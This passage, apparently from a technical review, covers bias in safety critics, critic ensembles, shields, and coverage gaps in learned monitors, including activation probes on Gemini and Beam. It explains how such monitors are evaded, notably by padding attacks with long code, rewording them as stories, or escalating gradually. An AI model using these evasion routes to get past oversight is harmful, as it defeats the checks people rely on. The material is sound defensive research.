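Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true danger of 0.10. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03, so no single estimate is biased. The lowest of ten such errors, however, lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero. The lowest estimate therefore averages

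$$0.10 - 1.54 \times 0.03 \approx 0.054.$$

A critic that takes this number as the danger of the state puts it at about half its true value. With two actions the average would be 0.083, and with a hundred it would be 0.025. The general rule, for errors $\epsilon_a$ that average zero, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \big(Q(s,a) + \epsilon_a\big)\Big] \le \min_a Q(s,a).$$

This is *minimisation bias*. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz described the opposite bias in reward estimates, which come out too high because agents take the maximum.

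The bias is largest when the actions are about equally dangerous. If one action has a danger of 0.02 and the other nine have 0.30, the lowest estimate almost always belongs to the safest action and averages about 0.02. More data also reduces the bias, because it makes the errors smaller.

The Bellman backup passes the bias on to earlier actions. A critic that assumes the agent will act as safely as it can from the next step on uses the target

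$$I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\min_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a').$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that leads to the state above gets a target that is too low by 0.046. If the state before it also offers ten equally dangerous actions, with fresh errors in their estimates, taking the minimum there lowers the estimate by another 0.046. An action leading to that earlier state then gets a target that is too low by 0.091. Its true discounted danger is 0.098, so after two backups the target is only about 0.007. The shortfalls would keep adding up as they do in SAILR's bound, except that an estimated probability can't fall below zero.

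A guard model trained on fixed labels takes no minimum during training and doesn't acquire this bias there.

### Actor-critic methods

Many safety critics never compute a minimum over actions. In an *actor-critic* method, a policy network (the actor) chooses the next action and the critic only evaluates it. But when training adjusts the actor to lower the critic's danger estimate, it gradually carries out the same minimisation, and the actor drifts towards actions whose danger the critic underestimates.

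Gao and colleagues adapt an argument that Fujimoto, Hoof and Meger made for rewards in 2018. Take one policy and update it slightly in two ways: $\pi$ is the result of lowering the true danger $Q$, and $\hat\pi$ is the result of lowering the estimate $\hat{Q}$. Averaged over states,

$$\hat{Q}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \hat{Q}(\pi) \;\le\; Q(\pi) \;\le\; Q(\hat\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ is better than $\pi$ at lowering the estimate, and the last because $\pi$ is better than $\hat\pi$ at lowering the true danger. The middle inequality is an assumption that the critic doesn't overestimate the danger of $\pi$, and it can fail if the critic is pessimistic. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic underestimates the danger of $\hat\pi$, the policy the agent will actually use.

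The actor's incentive to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates varies during training. Many constrained algorithms maximise the reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds a limit. The weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the estimated cost is over the limit and falls otherwise. When $\lambda = 0$, the actor ignores cost. The incentive is therefore strongest when the agent has recently been breaking the limit, which is a bad time for the critic to start underestimating cost.

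*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that a small error can move $\lambda$ in the wrong direction. If the true cost is just over the limit and the estimate just under it, the algorithm relaxes the penalty when it should tighten it. Reward estimates can tolerate more error, since they are useful as long as they rank the actions correctly. A cost estimate has to fall on the correct side of a fixed limit, as does the danger estimate of a monitor with a fixed threshold. The paper also explains that *off-policy* methods, which reuse data from older versions of the agent, suffer more because their data match the current agent's behaviour less well. The errors are therefore larger, and the lowest estimate is further from the true cost.

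### Measuring the bias

The direct test compares the critic's estimates with what happens when the agent runs on.

1. Freeze the critic and the policy.
2. Collect states and actions from recent runs, including plenty with estimates near the threshold.
3. Starting from each one, run the policy that the estimates assume. For SQRL this is the agent with its filter on, and for SAILR it is the backup from the second step onwards.
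4. Add up the costs until the episode ends, using the critic's own discount factor. This total is a *Monte Carlo return*.
5. Subtract the return from the estimate and average the differences. A negative average means optimism.

A single return is a poor estimate of the danger, because a run either fails or doesn't. For an action with a true danger of 0.10, the average of 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to detect the shortfall of 0.046 in the example. With 100 runs the standard error is 0.03, and the same shortfall could be chance. A designer who only wants to measure the average bias can start each run from a different state. But overestimates on open floor can cancel underestimates beside a ledge, so it is worth splitting the results by situation and by how close the estimate is to the threshold.

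In their 1,000-episode comparison, Gao and colleagues found two algorithms to be optimistic, CPO and PID Lagrangian, which sets $\lambda$ with a feedback controller. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* used 100 episodes to test SAC-Lag, an off-policy method with a Lagrange multiplier, and found severe underestimation along with frequent violations of the cost limit. Both papers show the size of the bias only in graphs, in units of each task's cost, so there is no typical figure that a designer could add to a critic's estimates.

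The test needs an environment where the agent can fail a few hundred times, so for most physical systems it has to run in a simulator. In that case, it measures the bias under the simulator's dynamics.

### Margins from several critics

One way to correct the bias is to train several critics and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), the method that *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposed in 2024, replaces the danger estimate with an upper confidence bound:

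$$\hat{Q}_{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\,\hat{Q}_i(s,a) + k \cdot \text{sd}_i\,\hat{Q}_i(s,a).$$

If four critics rate an action's danger at 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.11, the mean is 0.07 and the standard deviation is about 0.025. The upper bound, which is the mean plus $k$ standard deviations, is 0.083 for $k = 0.5$ and 0.121 for $k = 2$. A monitor with a threshold of 0.10 would allow the action if it used the mean, but block it if it used the bound with $k = 2$.

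In CAL's experiments, a higher $k$ generally reduced the cost, but too high a $k$ limited the reward. With $k = 0$, the agent broke the limit much more often, and on two of the tasks it never learned to meet it. CAL also has a second component that damps the swings in $\lambda$ and keeps the agent near one behaviour. Data then accumulate around that behaviour, the critics' estimates converge, and the margin shrinks. The smaller margin recovers some of the reward lost to pessimism, provided that the estimates converge because they are accurate.

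The critics may agree because they share an error. CAL's critics have the same architecture and learn from the same data, and differ only in their initial weights. To see how much this matters, suppose the monitor in the ten-action example has four critics and the true danger is still 0.10. The monitor takes the critics' highest estimate for each action, then picks the action for which that maximum is lowest.

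| Correlation between the critics' errors | Average lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 |
| 1 (identical) | 0.054 |

Four independent critics happen to cancel the bias almost exactly, but with a correlation of 0.9 they remove only about a quarter of it. Gao and colleagues tested using the higher of two cost critics' estimates and found that it reduced the underestimation without eliminating it. They attributed what was left to correlation between the networks. Using one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it would remove the bias if their errors were independent, but in actor-critic methods the policy changes so slowly that the two networks stay similar.

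Optimism is worse when failures are rare, because every critic then trains mostly on harmless examples. On one button-pressing task with sparse costs, CAL's upper bound, which was meant to be pessimistic, did not exceed the true cost early in training.

A more recent variant has the same limit. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) have each critic predict a spread of possible costs instead of one average. They pool all the critics' predictions and discard the lowest. If 90% of the pooled predictions are 0 and 10% are 1, discarding the lowest tenth raises the average from 0.10 to 0.11. If every prediction is 0, the average stays at 0. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not control costs effectively while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

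### The highest of four critics in a shield

The methods so far use pessimism mainly to train the agent. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use it in a monitor, called a shield. Their agent adapts to a new task by reading a record of its earlier attempts, without updating its parameters. The shield takes the highest of four critics' predictions of future cost and compares it with the episode's remaining cost budget. An action predicted to stay within the budget keeps its normal weight. If the predicted cost exceeds the budget by $x$, the shield multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-x}$, so an excess of 2 leaves about 14% of the weight. The shield can therefore still choose an action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget.

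Kwon and colleagues also tested whether taking the highest estimate makes the critic more consistent. For each recorded step, the estimate should be at least the cost that followed plus the discounted lowest estimate at the next step. This condition resembles SAILR's, and checking it needs no extra runs. The table gives the share of steps that met it.

| Environment | Mean of four critics | Highest of four critics |
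|---|---|---|
| Dark room (grid world) | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Car robot | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| Half-cheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Taking the highest estimate helped in three environments and hurt in two. It can hurt because it raises the next step's estimate as well as the current one. If the next one rises more, the current estimate no longer covers what follows it, and the check fails.

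Passing this check is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a critic that rated every action at zero would pass on every step without a cost, and most steps in a fairly safe agent's record have no cost. The Monte Carlo comparison would expose such a critic at once.

With the shield, the agent's average cost in the dark room fell from 1.66 to 0.87 while its return rose from 0.62 to 0.90. The ant's cost fell by 74% and its return rose by 31%. The half-cheetah's cost fell by 81%, but its return fell by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield was too conservative there because its model predicted the half-cheetah's next state least accurately. They compared agents with and without the whole shield, so the results don't show how much the pessimism contributed. When they varied the budget, violations occurred mostly at budgets near zero, where a small error is enough to cause one.

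In the published algorithm, the deployed shield multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment, before comparing it with the predicted cost. This removes part of the safety margin that the four critics provide.

### Extra cost near remembered failures

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), needs no ensemble. It stores the unsafe states that the agent has recently visited and adds an artificial cost to states that resemble them. The critic then learns from the sum of the real and artificial costs.

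To compute the artificial cost, MICE compresses the current state to a short vector and finds the ten most similar vectors in the memory. With $d_i$ for the distance to each one, the cost is

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{d_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001.$$

A remembered state counts fully at distance 0, half at about 0.03, and 9% at 0.1. The extra cost is therefore concentrated close to known failures. MICE rescales this cost and multiplies it by a factor $\beta$, which depends on a running version of the Monte Carlo test. $\beta$ goes up when the critic's estimates are below the costs observed in recent runs and down when they are above.

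Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with six random seeds and 10 million training steps each. The bias moved close to zero. On the locomotion tasks, the average cost stayed under the limit of 25 throughout training, and rewards were similar to or higher than those of the comparison methods. They show the bias and the change in violations in graphs, without giving numbers.

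They also replaced the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15. The reward fell, and the agent violated the limit more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimates of safe and dangerous actions alike, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

MICE assumes that states close together are similarly dangerous. This is reasonable for a robot near an obstacle, but much less so for shell commands, where the commands to delete a local branch and a shared one may differ by a single word. MICE also assumes that the agent has already failed in the relevant places, since a hazard it has never met adds nothing to the memory. Because MICE keeps only unsafe states from the previous round of training, a hazard the agent has avoided for a while drops out of the memory.

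Another weakness of the update for $\beta$ is that the correction fades even if the critic is still optimistic. The $n$th update multiplies the result by $\gamma^n$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is below 0.01 after about 460 updates. Gao and colleagues need this fading to prove that the estimates converge to the true values. Their proof covers only critics that store a separate number for every state and action, and it requires each pair to be tried infinitely often. Under those conditions the critic's original errors disappear too. In a neural network they may persist, so the Monte Carlo test is worth repeating late in training, after the correction has faded.

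### Does pessimism cause over-intervention?

The usual objection to all these methods is that a monitor with inflated danger estimates will block too many actions. CAL's results at high $k$ and the constants in the MICE experiment support this objection. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) raise it against the *conservative safety critic*, a 2021 method that increases the danger estimates for all of the agent's new actions. They argue that the method blurs the boundary between dangerous actions and merely unfamiliar ones.

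The paper compares the critics' maps of danger with the true map on a task in which a car has to avoid 20 hazards. The map's slopes indicate which direction is safer for the agent. The error in these slopes was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic, 1.95 for the conservative one, and 0.10 for the paper's own method, the Uncertain Safety Critic.

The Uncertain Safety Critic applies more pessimism where the critic's estimates are less certain. For each recorded action it computes an uncertainty score $u$, which is high if the other examples in the training batch do little to constrain the estimate. The strength of the pessimism is $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A second step, called refinement, picks the most uncertain actions and moves their estimates towards the costs of similar actions whose estimates have low uncertainty. Like MICE, refinement assumes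 that danger changes smoothly between similar cases, so it could underestimate a narrow hazard.

The headline result is a reduction in safety violations of about 40%. As Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) make explicit in the short version of *Safe But Not Sorry*, the baseline is an agent with no safety mechanism. The figure comes from a task in which the car has to press the right button among hazards, with a cost limit of 5. These are the averages during training:

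| Method | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 9.50 | 6.20 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 5.96 | 5.12 |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.57 | 5.48 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.02 | 6.38 |

The reduction is 37%, and both other critics achieved a slightly lower cost. The Uncertain Safety Critic's advantage on this task is its reward, the highest of the four. On a harder version with more hazards, it beat the conservative critic on both measures, with a cost of 6.32 against 6.49 and a reward of 7.69 against 6.45. Without the refinement step, its cost on the harder version was 8.02.

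The trained agents then did ten test runs on each version. The agent with the Uncertain Safety Critic pressed the right button every time. With the conservative critic, the agent succeeded in 70% of runs on the easier version and 80% on the harder one. This fits the claim that targeted pessimism reduces over-intervention, but with only ten runs, the difference between seven successes and ten could be luck. The agent with the ordinary critic did worst, succeeding in 50% and 0% of runs, and incurred no cost on either version. Since that critic had no added pessimism, pessimism can't be the only reason agents gave up on the task.

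Safety was unacceptable despite the gain in completed tasks. The average test cost with the Uncertain Safety Critic was 15.9 on the easier version and 13.6 on the harder one, both about three times the limit. With the conservative critic, it was 7.9 on the easier version and 14.1 on the harder one.

There is also some doubt about what produced these results. Bethell and colleagues describe a penalty that raises the danger estimates of untried actions. But in the formula printed in both versions of the paper, the penalty shrinks as those estimates fall, so minimising it would make untried actions look safer. The refinement formula appears to average the neighbours' costs for a single step, although the critic is meant to predict all later costs as well. The code may differ from the formulas. Designers should test the method on a small problem with known danger values before relying on the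 paper's explanation.

Some evidence from outside simulation suggests that a pessimistic margin can be used without greatly reducing performance. CAL also set bids on a real advertising platform, where the constraint was each advertiser's target for return on investment. In the last of four weekly rounds, it brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method and had the lowest violation rate, 17.3% against 19.5% to 23.1% for the others. CAL's damping of $\lambda$ may explain part of this result.

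All these experiments measure over-intervention indirectly, through lost reward or unfinished tasks, which can have other causes. A monitor's designer can measure it directly by letting blocked actions go ahead in a simulator and counting how many are harmless. If most false alarms come from a few kinds of situation, lowering the margin only in those situations reduces safety less than lowering it everywhere.

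Targeted pessimism depends on the critic being uncertain where it is wrong. The Uncertain Safety Critic adds least to an estimate that is both confident and low, and an ensemble adds nothing where its members agree. If the training data contain many harmless examples of an action but none of the rare cases in which it does damage, the critic will confidently estimate low danger, and these corrections will barely change that estimate.

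## Finding the situations the monitor has not learned

A learned monitor gives a danger estimate for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. In these coverage gaps, the estimate rests on patterns that worked for familiar cases, and it can be wrong even when the monitor's confidence is high. Taking the highest of several critics' estimates helps only if their estimates happen to differ there.

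The simplest activation probe gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score and averages the scores. Suppose the tokens of a cyberattack request score +5 and the tokens of ordinary code score −3, on a scale where 0 means a 50% chance of harm. A 1,000-token attack averages +5, which gives a danger estimate of 0.99. If the attacker pastes 900,000 tokens of code after it, the average drops to −2.99 and the estimate to 0.05, even though the request is just as harmful. Averaging works well on short prompts, so training on short prompts does not push the probe away from it.

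Kramár and colleagues tested an averaging probe of this kind on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts.

A low average error can hide a gap of this size. The probe mentioned earlier that missed 88% of long attacks was an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others. If 1% of the attacks in a test set were long, it would miss 10.8% of all attacks, only 0.8 points more than its miss rate on short ones, and few designers would investigate that difference. The researchers' summary measure counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses. By that measure, the attention probe's error was 3.5%, compared with 2.0% for the best classifier they tested.

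### Where gaps come from

Some gaps exist because failures are rare. Suppose a command destroys data once in 1,000 uses. A training set with 500 uses of that command has a 61% chance of containing no failures, and a critic that fits a failure-free set perfectly will estimate the danger as zero. Collecting more ordinary data closes this gap slowly. Where failures are tolerable, it is much faster to provoke them on purpose, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did for Recovery RL.

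Other gaps appear when deployment differs from training. Users may write longer prompts, a company may install the agent on servers with an unusual layout, or the developer may replace the model that the monitor watches. A larger training set doesn't help if all of it comes from the old conditions.

The monitor also creates gaps in what it can learn by blocking actions. If it allows a dangerous action, the resulting damage eventually reveals the mistake, but if it blocks an action, the log records only the block, not whether the action would have caused harm. A hundred blocks of a harmless command leave the same record as a hundred prevented disasters, so the log never exposes false alarms, and a designer could easily mistake them for successes. Retraining on the log doesn't solve the problem. If the designer labels the blocked actions as dangerous, the new monitor is trained on the false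 alarms, and if the designer leaves them out, it has no data on those actions.

This problem is milder for monitors that judge text, because a reviewer can read a blocked reply and decide whether it was harmful without sending it to anyone. But nobody can tell by looking at a blocked movement whether it would have made a robot fall, and even an expert may be unsure what a blocked shell command would have done on a particular server.

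### Long prompts to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues used short attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They made long attacks by putting harmful requests before, after or between whole code repositories. Their long harmless prompts, built in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and set the thresholds without any long prompts.

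An attention probe computes a weighted average, so code can still outweigh an attack. For 1,000 attack tokens to make up half of the total weight alongside 900,000 tokens of code, each attack token needs 900 times the weight of a code token. An alternative that the paper calls MultiMax uses the highest token score instead of an average. Extra code can't lower that maximum, but each additional token could cause a false alarm. As a compromise, the researchers selected a probe that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

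| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to the maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
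| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Switching to the maximum eliminated misses on long attacks, but the probe then flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The window probe and the probe trained on long prompts both closed most of the gap with a tolerable false-alarm rate. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The window probe's better architecture avoided that cost, but the researchers chose it after comparing test errors, so the long prompts were not a fully independent test of it.

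The other gaps remained. The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and gradually turns malicious, even though the training data included such attacks. The training data did not include the red-team attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. On these, the selected probe did hardly better than the plain attention probe, so the fix for length barely helped with rewording. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

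They also built a *cascade*, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Referring 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. But a cascade doesn't protect against the probe's confident mistakes. The long attack with an estimate of 0.05 would count as a clear case and never reach the language model. A larger model can also have the gap between short and long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

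### Cyber misuse and the source of the data

More training data can still leave a gap in what a monitor has learned if the data comes from the wrong source. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a language model made by Reflection AI. The probe updates a running summary of the conversation at every token, so its score can reflect earlier messages. It learned from about a million labelled passages in 52,387 conversations. These came from deployment, outside vendors and a synthetic campaign in which an automated attacker tried to get AI agents to carry out harmful tasks.

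To test transfer, the researchers trained one version on the campaign alone and another on slightly fewer passages drawn from all the sources. The scores below measure how well each version ranks harmful passages above harmless ones at false-alarm rates up to 10%. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Score on new campaign conversations | Score on deployment and vendor conversations |
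|---|---|---|
| Campaign only (325,469 passages) | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixed sources (316,228 passages) | 0.930 | 0.836 |

Mixing the sources made results almost no worse on the campaign and 0.138 better elsewhere. The amount of data was about the same, so the improvement came from its variety.

Alfano and colleagues also tested shifts within the campaign and found much smaller losses. A probe trained on simulated tool responses scored 0.012 lower on conversations with real tools than one trained on real tools. The largest loss, 0.029, came from training on conversations by another model, DeepSeek V4.1, and testing on Beam's. A designer who had tested only these shifts would have concluded that the probe transfers well and missed the much larger drop on real traffic.

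The full probe, trained on every source, detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7% by reading the text. Both thresholds were chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At this setting, the probe still missed more of the harmful conversations from deployment (7.5%) than of those from campaigns (2.2%). The gap was wider at a stricter 1% setting, where it missed 27.3% from deployment and 7.9% from campaigns.

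The false-alarm rate also varied with the source of the data. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset, but 19.3% of harmless conversations from one vendor, with a standard error of 8.6 points. A threshold chosen on one mixture of data therefore doesn't guarantee the same false-alarm rate on another, which is a problem of calibration as well as coverage.

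The labels may also have gaps, because a language model judged which passages were harmful, both for training and for testing. In harmful conversations, the probe flagged some passages that the judge had labeled harmless, and many of them looked harmful when the researchers read them. A kind of harm that both the judge and the probe overlook would not appear in any of these figures.

### Replacing the monitored model

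A probe reads one model's activations, so a new model changes its input completely. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions, and found that the probes performed at chance level.

Their solution describes each input by its similarity to several hundred reference examples. Any model can process the same examples, so the description has the same format for every model. In each task the researchers tested, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance performance. The tasks included detecting unsafe replies and predicting whether a maths solution would be correct.

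The average again hides a failure on one model. The maths probes scored 78.0 on models from the group used for development but 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, on the usual scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B scored 78.5, so the model's activations did contain the information, but in a form the earlier probes had not learned to detect. Discovering this required labelled examples from the new model.

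Such examples can be scarce. When Bakker and Louizos tested three newer models on one set of harmful prompts, only 1.0% to 4.8% of the replies were unsafe. At those rates, a test split of 200 prompts would contain two to ten unsafe replies, too few to measure a miss rate.

Situations the monitor has not learned may be detectable without labels, by their distance from the reference examples. When both the model and the dataset changed, transfer from curated prompts to real conversations was worse (65.1) than transfer in the opposite direction (79.6), and the real conversations were further from their nearest reference examples. Bakker and Louizos offer this as a suggestion and have not yet developed it into a method for predicting failures.

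### Training the critic before the agent

In reinforcement learning, a critic that starts learning at the same time as the agent has at first learned almost none of the situations the agent can meet. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, measured how much it helps if the critic learns them beforehand. Their agent drives through a simulated city by choosing among *options*, behaviours that last several steps. Each option takes the car to the next intersection in one direction.

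Hand-written rules give the probability that each step is safe. The critic learns the probability that the whole option is safe, which is the product of the step probabilities, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. An option with ten steps that are each 99% safe has a 0.904 probability of being safe, or a danger of about 0.10. The shield then makes dangerous options less likely in proportion to these probabilities.

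This value doesn't depend on what the agent chooses after the option ends, so the designer can train the critic on data from any agent, including one that deliberately visits every part of the map. SQRL's critic doesn't have this advantage because it estimates failure under one particular filtered policy.

The researchers compared both versions with an agent that receives a Lagrangian penalty for violations. On a small map where the car sometimes repeats its previous move by accident, the version with a pretrained critic had 99% fewer violations than this agent, and the version that learned online had 80% fewer. On a larger map, the pretrained version had almost no violations and the online version had 83% fewer than the agent. Data collected beforehand could therefore have prevented most of the online version's remaining violations.

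Pretraining moves the risks of learning to an earlier stage, and the reported counts seem to leave out any violations that happened there. The agent also drove on the same map the critic had trained on, with noise-free sensors. The experiment shows the value of training on a known environment in advance, but it doesn't test a new one.

### Exploring beyond the shield

Hidden outcomes are a direct problem for a shield that learns during use. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The method counts how often each transition occurs, uses the counts to compute a range for each probability, and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

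Suppose the data put an action's danger between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower end and allows it. The robust shield therefore treats a barely tested action with this range the same as a well-studied action with a danger of 30%. More data might show that the barely tested action's danger is below the limit, but those data can't be collected while the shield blocks the action.

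The paper's solution is to ignore the shield on 5% of steps and have the agent pick at random from all actions, including the blocked ones. When the researchers restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two of the five environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

Caution about unfamiliar actions didn't always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the robust shield led to less safe final policies than the optimistic one. The agent had found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the range of estimated danger for that route became narrow. Safer routes with little data had wide ranges and therefore looked worse, so the shield forced the agent to stay on the mediocre route.

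Random exploration at this rate means about five unshielded choices in a 100-step episode, which could do real damage outside a simulator. A designer can instead replay a random sample of blocked commands in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system where damage doesn't matter. The sample has to be random because blocks that engineers pick for looking mistaken are unlikely to represent the rest.

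### Counting uncertainty as danger

Another approach lets the agent expand its territory gradually, without ever overriding the filter. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train an ensemble of models to predict the agent's next state. If the prediction is too uncertain, their method, Dyna-SAuR, treats the step as a failure. A state–action pair counts as acceptable only if

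$$s \text{ is not a failure state} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{H}(\hat{S}') \le \lambda,$$

where $\mathbb{H}(\hat{S}')$ is the entropy of the predicted next state, a measure of how spread out the prediction is, and $\lambda$ is the limit.

The filter trains entirely inside the learned model. It receives a reward of 1 for each acceptable step. Leaving the acceptable region incurs a large penalty and ends the simulated run. The agent then practises in the real environment under this filter. The data it collects make the model more certain near the edge of the region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

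On a task where a cart balances a pole while moving to a target, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure in training and ended with the highest reward of the safe methods. On a simulated two-legged walker, its reward matched that of a standard Lagrangian method. Over ten random seeds, the other methods had at least 100 times as many failures as Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. These counts exclude any failures that occurred while collecting the initial data.

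The default reduced performance somewhat, and a similar method with no safety mechanism got more reward on both tasks. On the walker, whose state has 17 dimensions, the region of certainty grew slowly and the reward levelled off. Eisele and colleagues name this as a limitation. The number of unfamiliar combinations grows quickly with the number of dimensions, so the same default would probably restrict a robot with cameras or a coding agent more.

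*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the idea to robots that work from camera images. A *latent* safety filter compresses the image to a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. The researchers point out that such filters can confidently rate a risky, unfamiliar situation as safe, so their filter avoids high uncertainty as well as known failures. They report that it anticipated hazards in simulation and on a real robot arm.

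They set the uncertainty limit with *conformal prediction*. The basic version sorts the uncertainty scores of held-out familiar examples and uses a high one as the limit. With 1,000 examples and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is the 951st lowest score. A new familiar example exceeds this limit at most 5% of the time. This guarantee does not cover how many unfamiliar examples exceed the limit.

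### A coverage audit

Before deployment, a designer can look for gaps by deliberately creating situations the monitor may not have learned. The table gives examples for a monitor that approves a coding agent's commands.

| Shift | What to leave out of training |
|---|---|
| Length | All sessions above a certain number of tokens |
| Customer | Every session from one company with unusual servers |
| Tool | All database commands |
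| Agent | All sessions by the newest model |
| Wording | Harmful requests that a red team has rewritten |
| Gradual escalation | Sessions in which only the combination of steps is harmful |

For each shift, the audit then works as follows.

1. Train the monitor without that group. Keep related sessions together, because a random split would put near-copies of the test cases into the training data.
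2. Set the threshold on the remaining data and leave it alone. Adjusting it on the held-out group would hide the effect of the shift.
3. Count misses and false alarms separately, and compare them with the rates on familiar data. Ten misses among 100 attacks are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 17%, so small groups can reveal only large gaps.
4. Replay a random sample of blocked actions in the sandbox and count the harmless ones. No other step measures false alarms among the actions that the monitor blocks in use.
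5. Train the final monitor on all the groups except one that has played no part in any design decision. The miss rate on this group is the best available hint of what will happen on a shift that nobody listed.

The designer also has to decide what happens to unfamiliar inputs once the monitor is in use. Kramár and colleagues' error rates allow a rough comparison for long prompts. Suppose a million prompts arrive, 2% of them are long, and one in 1,000 long prompts is an attack. Then 20 of the 20,000 long prompts are attacks.

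| Default for long prompts | Expected misses | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the attention probe | 17.6 | 0 |
| Use the ten-token-window probe | 0.6 | 246 |
| Ask Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2 | 140 |
| Block them all | 0 | 19,980 |

Blocking everything causes about 1,100 false alarms for each additional attack it stops. Sending long prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash causes about nine, but adds the expense of having a large model read 20,000 very long prompts. Blocking would be reasonable only if a single successful attack were extremely harmful or if hardly anyone had a legitimate use for long prompts.

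This comparison is possible because length is easy to detect and somebody has measured the error rates. For shifts that nobody listed, the monitor needs a general test of unfamiliarity, such as ensemble disagreement or distance from the training examples. The designer can count how many of the monitor's misses on the held-out groups the test would have flagged. If it flags few of them, a cautious default adds false alarms but little safety.

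Because false alarms add up over a session, such a test needs a strict limit. To interrupt at most 5% of harmless 100-step sessions, it can flag only about 0.05% of familiar steps, assuming its errors are independent. Setting a limit that strict with conformal prediction takes about 2,000 familiar examples. A false alarm disrupts the user less if the monitor asks them to confirm the unfamiliar step instead of blocking it, as long as the requests are rare enough for the user to read them.

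## Allowing for selection against the monitor's estimate

A coverage audit counts misses on a fixed set of test cases. Many deployed systems, however, generate several candidate actions and carry out the one with the best score, or keep trying until one passes. Both procedures favour candidates whose danger the monitor happens to underestimate, so misses can be much more common among the actions carried out than in the audit. Taking the lowest of several noisy danger estimates makes a critic optimistic during training, and it has the same effect at run time, even if the trained monitor is unbiased.

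### The best of sixteen

The simplest case is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N replies to a prompt and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A *reward model* is a network that predicts how good people would find a reply, so a high score is good, unlike a high danger estimate.

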